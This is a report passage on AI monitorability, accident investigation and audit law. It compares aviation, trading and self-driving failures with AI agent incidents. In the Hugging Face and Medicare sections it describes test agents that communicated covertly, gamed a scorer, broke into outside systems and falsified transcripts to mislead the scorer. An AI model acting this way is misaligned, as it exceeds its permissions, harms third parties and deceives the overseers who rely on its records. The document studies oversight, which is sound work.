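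Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, though it bases this on indirect measures that it calls imperfect.

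### What should an auditor check a trace against?

The case for keeping reasoning traces is that they still contain information that may exist nowhere else. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring traces is imperfect, like all known oversight methods, but promising enough to use alongside the others. They also warn that the ability to monitor traces is fragile, and ask developers to consider how their design choices affect it.

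A trace is more useful for what it includes than for what it omits. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague's note influenced the agent, and the note does not appear in the trace. If 70% of real influences appear in traces and false ones never do, the chance falls to 23%. If only 35.5% appear, as with the earlier-answer hint, it falls to 39%. Neither figure would justify ruling the note out. If the note does appear, the auditor has something specific to test, although the trace may be wrong about that too.

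A convincing account of a system's reasoning can make a review of its actions less accurate. In one simulated AISI test, a reviewing model missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame. The published material includes neither an explanation for the difference nor the number of records reviewed. In other experiments, reasoning helped reviewers notice problems. Until researchers know when seeing the reasoning helps, an auditor would be wise to form a first view from the actions alone.

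UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of a system's "actions, outputs, and other available evidence". In the e-mail case, the tool calls would show whether the agent looked up who the recipient was, the customer records would show whether the recipient was the accountant, and the approval entry would show whether a person had seen the account number. The auditor could then run the agent repeatedly without the accountant's name to test whether the name made any difference. If the agent disclosed the number just as often without the name, the auditor should reject the explanation in the trace. If the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can run that test, and the auditor can confirm that the explanation fits the facts but not that it was why the agent acted.

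## What have investigators been able to establish after real failures?

The e-mail auditor had the company's log, its customer records and perhaps a model to replay. After real failures, investigators have often had to request such evidence from the company whose conduct was in question. Aviation is the main exception, because state investigators take possession of the recorders.

### The 737 MAX crashes

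Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. Their software included MCAS, a function that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, led the first investigation. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) helped it download and analyse both of the aircraft's recorders. Searchers did not find the voice recorder until 14 January 2019, according to the accident archive BAAA, but they recovered the flight data recorder within days. It had recorded repeated automatic nose-down commands, which the pilots kept countering. It had also recorded a difference of about 21 degrees between the readings of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors,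 vanes that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

The flight recorder data showed what the aircraft did, but not why its software relied on a faulty vane. Recording more parameters would not have captured the design decisions behind this, which KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) pieced together largely from design documents. MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing had increased the maximum horizontal tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation, yet the flight manuals did not describe MCAS. According to Euronews's (2019) summary of the findings, nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned.

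Boeing's later changes were also to the design. According to Boeing, MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes so hard that the pilot can't override it with the control column.

Investigators could not settle some questions. KNKT traced the false readings to a badly calibrated replacement sensor, but could not establish that the mechanic who fitted it had tested it properly. In the Ethiopian case, Ethiopia's investigators and the NTSB used the same recordings, but the former blamed an electrical fault for the bad sensor data, while the NTSB argued that a bird or another object had probably struck the sensor.

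Knowing the sequence of events also did not prevent the second crash. In December 2018, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a congressional committee made the estimate public only a year later. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge over deceiving FAA officials about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors tried.

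### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of orders to the exchanges in response to 212 ordinary customer orders. In about 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million.

Investigators could easily work out what happened in the market because the exchanges kept their own records of every order. The SEC could also demand Knight's internal messages and software history. Its settlement order of October 2013 traces the failure to an update made a few days before the failure, when a technician copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it back on. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that was meant to stop this function and had not retested it, so the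 function kept sending orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which spread the fault to all eight.

The SEC also found that, in about the last hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails identifying the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

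The order does not explain why the technician missed the eighth server. It gives more weight to Knight's lack of a written procedure requiring a second person to check the work. The SEC charged no individuals in the case, its first under the Market Access Rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

### What Uber's test car recorded

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it.

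Because the car was still in development, it stored much of what the compulsory recorders leave out, including each object its software detected and the object's classification and predicted path. Uber held this data and gave it to the investigators. They compared the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's own modules in the vehicle, and the two matched, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Volvo's modules had no record of Uber's detections or classifications, so the investigators had to rely on Uber for these.

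The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
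| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second, as it was designed to. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The software gave the operator no alert during that second. Afterwards, it was programmed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

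The logged speeds allow an estimate of whether the car could have stopped without the reclassifications. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. It was just under 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before the impact, so it could have stopped if the software had expected the pedestrian to keep walking. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it needed about 40 metres to stop and was about 22 metres away.

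Volvo's own emergency braking might also have saved her, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, but Uber had an interest in that claim too.

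The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A camera facing her showed that she had looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds.

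A communication delay in the data left one small uncertainty about whether the gradual slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Uber rarely reviewed the recordings it had of its operators. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. According to Fortune, its self-driving unit had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan.

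The agency does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### The part of the video that Cruise's regulators missed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

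The car's cameras had recorded everything, but only Cruise had the recordings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met the company the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed it ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. It then paid the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to the firm's January 2024 report, Cruise's representatives knew about the dragging before the meetings. They planned to play the full video and let regulators notice the dragging for themselves, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback in some meetings. The firm found bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Exactly what the DMV saw is still in dispute.

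The technical cause was easier to establish. The engineering consultancy Exponent, which examined the car's data for the same report, concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to pull over after a side impact, but it should have stayed where it was after running someone over. Part of the woman's legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car.

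The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misrepresented the incident. The chief executive resigned in November. In 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over crash reports that left out the dragging, and another $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. Both penalties were for how Cruise described the crash, not for the decision to pull over.

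A full recording was therefore of limited use to the regulators while Cruise could choose how to present it. They might have learned the truth on the first day if the law had required Cruise to hand over a copy.

### A thousand agents and three investigators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI held nearly all the records. It invited two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to its offices to examine the agents' behaviour.

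METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the attack grew out of this search and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

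The investigators had six days on site, a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with the agents' written reasoning. On the first two visits, they worked with only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attack worked but would be a poor guide to how many agents stayed out of it. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by whether the agent had used the message board.

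With two separate records, the investigators could estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If the estimate rests on those 100 messages alone, the true share could plausibly be between about 82% and 95%.

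Some agents also experimented with making their transcripts show one command while another ran, because they believed the scorer would read the transcripts. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were all small tests and easy to recognise, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsification. A hash chain would not have exposed the false entries, because it only detects changes made after an entry is recorded.

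The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. That model accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One assistant's summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed if they had.

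OpenAI and METR agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions, covering 26 June to 13 July. They excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR writes that no removal affected its conclusions except where the text mentions it. It took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

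Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the decisions. The company had deactivated and encrypted the internal model used for about 95% of the agents, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. For a learned system, training data and scoring rules are the closest equivalent to the design documents that explained MCAS.

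Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* describes an outside analysis of the scoring rules by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training or running a model under different rules.

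OpenAI's technical report describes earlier warnings, including unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had seen models leave their test environment in late May but let the evaluation continue. The records that would show why staff did so are not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models or the employees.

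No court has yet decided who is legally responsible for the intrusion. California has filed a civil suit accusing OpenAI of knowingly testing risky models in an insecure environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. The suit could give outsiders access to the internal messages that METR's investigation did not cover.

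### Eighty-three days to an inbox

OpenAI also held the main evidence in a case from June 2026, when one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the access from an e-mail and had apparently not noticed it before then.

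Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Times are given in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
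| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI e-mails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia finds the e-mail in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies know | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The records had therefore existed since June, but nobody had searched them. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, a difference that time zones may explain. OpenAI then waited about a month before sending the e-mail. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they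 could decide whether to notify anyone.

OpenAI said in its e-mail that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The Australian government also believes that the agent reached no personal data. The public cannot easily tell how far the agency's own records support this. On 10 November the government published the 18 recommendations of a rapid review but withheld the review's findings and the report itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Services Australia helped carry out this review of an incident in which its own inbox had caused part of the delay.

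In October, an OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company conceded its first responses "fell short". In Bovens's terms, OpenAI gave an account to a forum, but there is little sign of consequences. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI is not expected to face penalties.

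Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models during tests and raises an alarm when one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He credited this monitoring with a much faster warning in another case, when OpenAI told New South Wales within 48 hours that an agent had improperly accessed one of the state's databases. OpenAI was already keeping records in June, so if he is right, the warning came faster because the company was checking activity as it happened.

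### Where the causes were

| Case | Main records | Who held them | What they established | What stayed unclear | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **737 MAX** | Flight and voice recorders, design documents | State investigators; Boeing for the design | Repeated nose-down commands based on one sensor | Sensor test (Lion Air); cause of sensor fault (Ethiopian) | Boeing, through a settlement |
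| **Knight Capital** | Orders, e-mails, software history | Exchanges and Knight | Old code active on one server | Why the technician missed it | Knight, through a penalty |
| **Uber, Tempe** | Detections, classifications, video | Uber, partly checked against Volvo's data | Repeated reclassification and delayed braking | Whether the slowdown had begun | The operator, in criminal court |
| **Cruise** | Video and vehicle data | Cruise | Wrong type of collision detected | What the DMV saw | Cruise, mainly for its reporting |
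| **Hugging Face** | Messages and transcripts | OpenAI | How the agents organised the attack | How training contributed; why staff continued | Undecided; California has sued |
| **Medicare portal** | Records of agent runs, government e-mails | OpenAI and the Australian government | Timing of the access and the delays | The review's findings | OpenAI, at a hearing without penalties |

In most of these cases, the operating records were good enough to reconstruct the sequence of actions. The explanation usually lay in choices people had made beforehand, such as using one sensor, discarding an object's earlier positions or leaving old code on a server. Even with a more detailed log, investigators have to look elsewhere for the reasons behind such choices. The clearest example is Tempe, where the log held every classification the software made, but investigators still had to ask Uber why the car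 waited a second before braking.

Ignored warnings also recur, but they are easier to recognise afterwards. Lion Air's aircraft had a similar problem on its previous flight, Knight's staff had received 97 e-mails, and OpenAI had signals in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. To decide whether ignoring a warning was unreasonable, an investigator would need to know how many similar warnings had led to nothing. If Knight's systems sent a hundred such messages on an ordinary morning, whoever designed an alarm that looked like routine mail was more at fault than the people who did not read it. Public accounts of these failures rarely include such a count.

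Who held the records mattered most when there was no independent record to check them against. The exchanges' records would have exposed any false account from Knight, and Volvo's modules offered a partial check on Uber, but the DMV had no independent view of the Cruise crash. The delivery drone would probably be closer to the Cruise case, since the company responsible for the landing would also hold the drone's camera images.

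### The failures that never reach an investigator

These six cases do not show how often autonomous systems fail or how well investigations usually go. They became known because people died, a firm publicly lost a fortune, or a company searched its own records and reported what it found. Unlike an airliner crash, an agent reading a file it should not have read may leave no trace that its victim notices.

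According to SGGP, California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. If the figures are right, the public knows of at most about a third of them. Financiarul cites a count of more than 100 such incidents across leading laboratories, but any such count depends on how hard each company has searched and how much it discloses. A company that searches its logs thoroughly may appear more dangerous than one that doesn't.

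According to Infobae, an Anthropic official told the Sydney hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face intrusion and found no similar cases involving Australian sites. This is reassuring if the records were complete and the search would have detected such a case, but nobody outside the company has published a check of either condition.

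## What does the law require, and who may check?

People outside Anthropic can repeat its search of the conversation records only if the company allows it or is legally required to allow it. Aviation has the oldest laws of this kind, but its regulators are still writing the rules for learned components.

### Aviation's rules are still in draft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can already impose requirements project by project, as it did for small aeroplanes in its special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). In November 2025 it published a first draft of general rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness".

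Whether the NPA would cover a system depends partly on how much the system does without a person. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) distinguishes automation that only gathers and analyses information (Level 0), AI that assists a person (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2) and AI that acts with little or no human intervention at the time (Level 3). The NPA covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The delivery drone's network learned from labelled pictures, which is supervised learning, so its training method is covered. But the drone chose the grass before its supervisor knew of the diversion, which looks like Level 3, a level the NPA does not cover.

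In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, which is guidance, not law. Proposed Issue 03 deals with Level 3 and covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

EASA suggests that regulators ask how an applicant will detect and manage falling performance, drifting data, misuse, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour once a system is in service. It also wants the amount of evidence to match how far people rely on the system. For example, a program that looks for cracks in photographs of a wing may need no formal qualification if an inspector also examines every photograph, but it does need qualification if the inspector examines only the photographs it flags. Engineers use similar reasoning in runtime assurance.

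The 2024 edition of the concept paper, Issue 02, goes further on recording than the recorder rules now in force. EASA devotes a chapter to explanation after the flight, and expects applicants to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interaction with the user, and to provide a means of retrieving them. The record should include warnings that an input lay outside the conditions for which the network was approved. The drone would therefore store the label "clear" and any such warning. An airliner's recorder doesn't have to store these. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, is also drafting a recorder standard for new kinds of aircraft, including drones. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE invites comments on draft AAM aircraft recording systems standard*, the standard would match the recorder to the type of operation and also cover the control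 station.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers untraceable "black box" systems unsuitable for aviation, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

None of EASA's proposed rules were binding as of September 2026. Comments on the notice of proposed amendment had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its replies, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work include pilot licensing, air traffic control and drone traffic services.

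Engineers also need an accepted way of showing that they meet such rules. EUROCAE and the American body SAE International are jointly writing one, called ED-324 and ARP6983. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes it as a development process for components built with machine learning. EUROCAE had planned to publish it by 31 December 2025, and released a draft for comment that August in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). It was still a draft in October 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave 31 December 2026 as the new target. The title has changed from a "process standard" for "certification approval" to the more modest-sounding "development and assurance considerations". Worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

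The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan, not a regulation. It favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It also relies on industry standards such as ARP6983, so a delay to that standard affects the United States as well. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) cites the first version of the roadmap and EASA's drafts as evidence that the rules for assuring software that predicts engine wear are "still being written".

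### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has general rules on logging and monitoring. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment, credit scoring, border control and remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. An agent that e-mails customers for an ordinary company would usually not qualify, so the Act would not require the log that an auditor needs to explain why the agent disclosed the account number.

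The Act divides most duties between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it at work.

| Article | Main duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| **12** | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider |
| **14** | Design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Provider |
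| **19** | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider |
| **26** | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer |
| **72** | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale, following a written plan | Provider |
| **73** | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Provider |

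High-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original date.

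Article 12 states the purposes of a log but mostly not its contents. VDE's *EU AI Act* lists the purposes as detecting risks and significant modifications, monitoring after sale, and overseeing the system in operation. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data serve these purposes, so a provider has to work that out from its own risk assessment. This flexibility is sensible for a law that covers both exam marking and border control, but it also means that a provider acting in good faith could leave out a field that a later auditor needs, such as who approved an action. Nian and colleagues showed that adding more entries cannot make up for a missing field of that kind.

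Remote biometric identification is the exception, because its log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) also includes the thresholds applied in this list. Without the threshold, an auditor could see that the system reported a match but not how close the resemblance had to be.

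Six months is much shorter than the five years for which EU trading firms keep records of their orders. It would have been enough in the Medicare case, where the Australian agency learned of the access after 84 days and would have had about 14 weeks left to ask for the logs. But it could easily be too short for a rejected job applicant who first suspects a pattern a year later, when other applicants compare their results. Providers and deployers may keep logs for longer, and other laws may require it, but the GDPR limits how long they can store logs that contain personal data.

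The 15-day limit in Article 73 starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Under a 15-day rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare access by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its e-mail. The rule would not have shortened the earlier 54 days, when nobody had searched the records. Article 72 is meant to prevent such delays, but it works only if the monitoring plan is specific. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* recommends plans that define what data to collect, which values trigger an investigation and which trigger a correction.

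Article 73 also protects evidence by barring the provider from investigating an incident in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, until it has told the authorities about the incident. For example, an engineer who retrains a faulty network on the day of an accident could destroy the only copy of the version involved in the accident.

### What should trigger an entry?

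Two draft standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on AI system logging, covers how to design a log, what its entries should contain and what should trigger an entry, such as software errors or outliers. It also covers the trade-offs between a log's usefulness and security, privacy and performance. The European draft *prEN 18229-1* follows the Act more closely. It has separate clauses for events that help to analyse hazards, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events needed for monitoring after sale. It also has rules on storing, retaining and protecting the log.

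Companies don't have to follow either standard. But if the Commission lists a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding part of the Act. The list of triggers in such a standard will probably matter more to many providers than the text of Article 12.

Logs that rely on triggers, like car crash recorders, miss events that don't set off the trigger. If the drone logs only errors and outliers, it won't record its network labeling the grass "clear" with 97% confidence. Logging every landing decision would avoid this, and landings are rare enough that the logs would take little storage.

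### Why aircraft and cars are mostly outside the Act

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars or aircraft. Article 2 exempts products covered by a list of older EU laws from all but a few provisions. The list includes laws on motor vehicles and on the design and production of drones. The Act instead amends those laws. Article 108 requires the Commission to take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when it writes aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, presents its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) as the response to that section.

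Section 2 includes Article 12 on logging and Article 14 on human oversight. It does not include Articles 19, 26, 72 and 73, so the six-month minimum, the deployer's duties, the monitoring plan and the 15-day report do not apply to aviation through Section 2. Aviation has its own versions of some of these requirements. For example, an airline generally has 72 hours to report a serious occurrence to its authority once it knows of it. Car makers follow the rules on crash and automated-driving recorders described earlier. Neither sector yet has a general duty in force to keep a record of what a learned component perceived.

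The drone's manufacturer could therefore comply with every EU law on AI and still have no record of what its network detected. Aviation law lets accident investigators take control of the evidence, but the AI Act creates no comparable body for recruitment software or AI agents.

### Who checks a high-risk system?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider checks its own system before sale for most high-risk uses. It compares its documentation with the Act's requirements, declares that the system conforms and registers it in an EU database. Outside bodies are involved mainly with biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval.

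National authorities may check afterwards and demand documentation, logs under the provider's control and, where necessary, training data. They may demand source code only when they cannot otherwise assess conformity and have exhausted the tests and checks based on documents and data, or found them insufficient. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

Large general-purpose models, like those behind most AI agents, come under a different part of the Act. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. This is the strongest legal power in the EU for outside inspection of frontier AI. The AI Office can use it when the Commission lacks information or suspects a serious risk, but it does not require regular audits.

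US states have taken different approaches to outside checks on large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A company that used none can comply by saying so. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, so outside checks would no longer be optional. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would make auditors enrol in a public registry before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors.

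The Illinois and California bills address separate problems. A yearly audit does little if a developer can hire a friendly firm with no experience, and registering auditors doesn't help much unless someone has to commission an audit. Enrolment is also a weaker safeguard than a licence, because a register entry records only that someone has declared themselves an auditor and is no evidence of their skill.

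Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because it is voluntary, a company that dismissed its auditor would break the accord but not the law. If the auditor found a serious problem, the company would decide first how to respond.

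### Who the auditor works for

Internal auditors work for the company whose system they audit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues for internal auditing and sets out a procedure for auditing a system throughout its development. Internal auditors can read design documents, question engineers and learn of problems earlier than any outsider. They can also object before launch, when changes are still easy to make. But their managers can overrule them, and the public may never see their report.

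A contracted auditor is an outsider who works under an agreement with the company. The agreement determines what the auditor can see and often what it may publish. METR took no fee for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but the investigation was close to this type because OpenAI had a say in both the questions and the published text.

An independent auditor, in the strict sense, has no agreement with the company it audits. Journalists, academics and campaign groups do this work, usually by testing a public product. They can choose what to investigate and publish whatever they find. But they depend on what the company makes public, and its terms of service may forbid the tests.

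| | Outputs | Model internals | Logs | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal auditor** | Yes, before and after launch | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| **Contracted auditor** | Yes | If the contract allows | Often those the company selects | If the contract allows |
| **Independent auditor** | Only of public products | Only if the weights are public | No, unless a court or law opens them | Former staff and whistleblowers |
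| **Authority with legal powers** | Yes | In limited cases | On request | Depends on the law |

The people with the most access therefore tend to have the least independence. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues look at how finance, environmental protection and health care have dealt with this problem, and conclude that audits alone are unlikely to produce accountability. Accountability also depends heavily on who selects and accredits the auditor, what the auditor has a right to see, and what happens after it reports.

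There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which auditors were allocated at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had their readings spot-checked. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Spot checks might work less well on AI audits, because the behaviour of an AI agent is harder to measure than smoke. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a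 central fund would be no harder, at least once there are enough qualified auditors.

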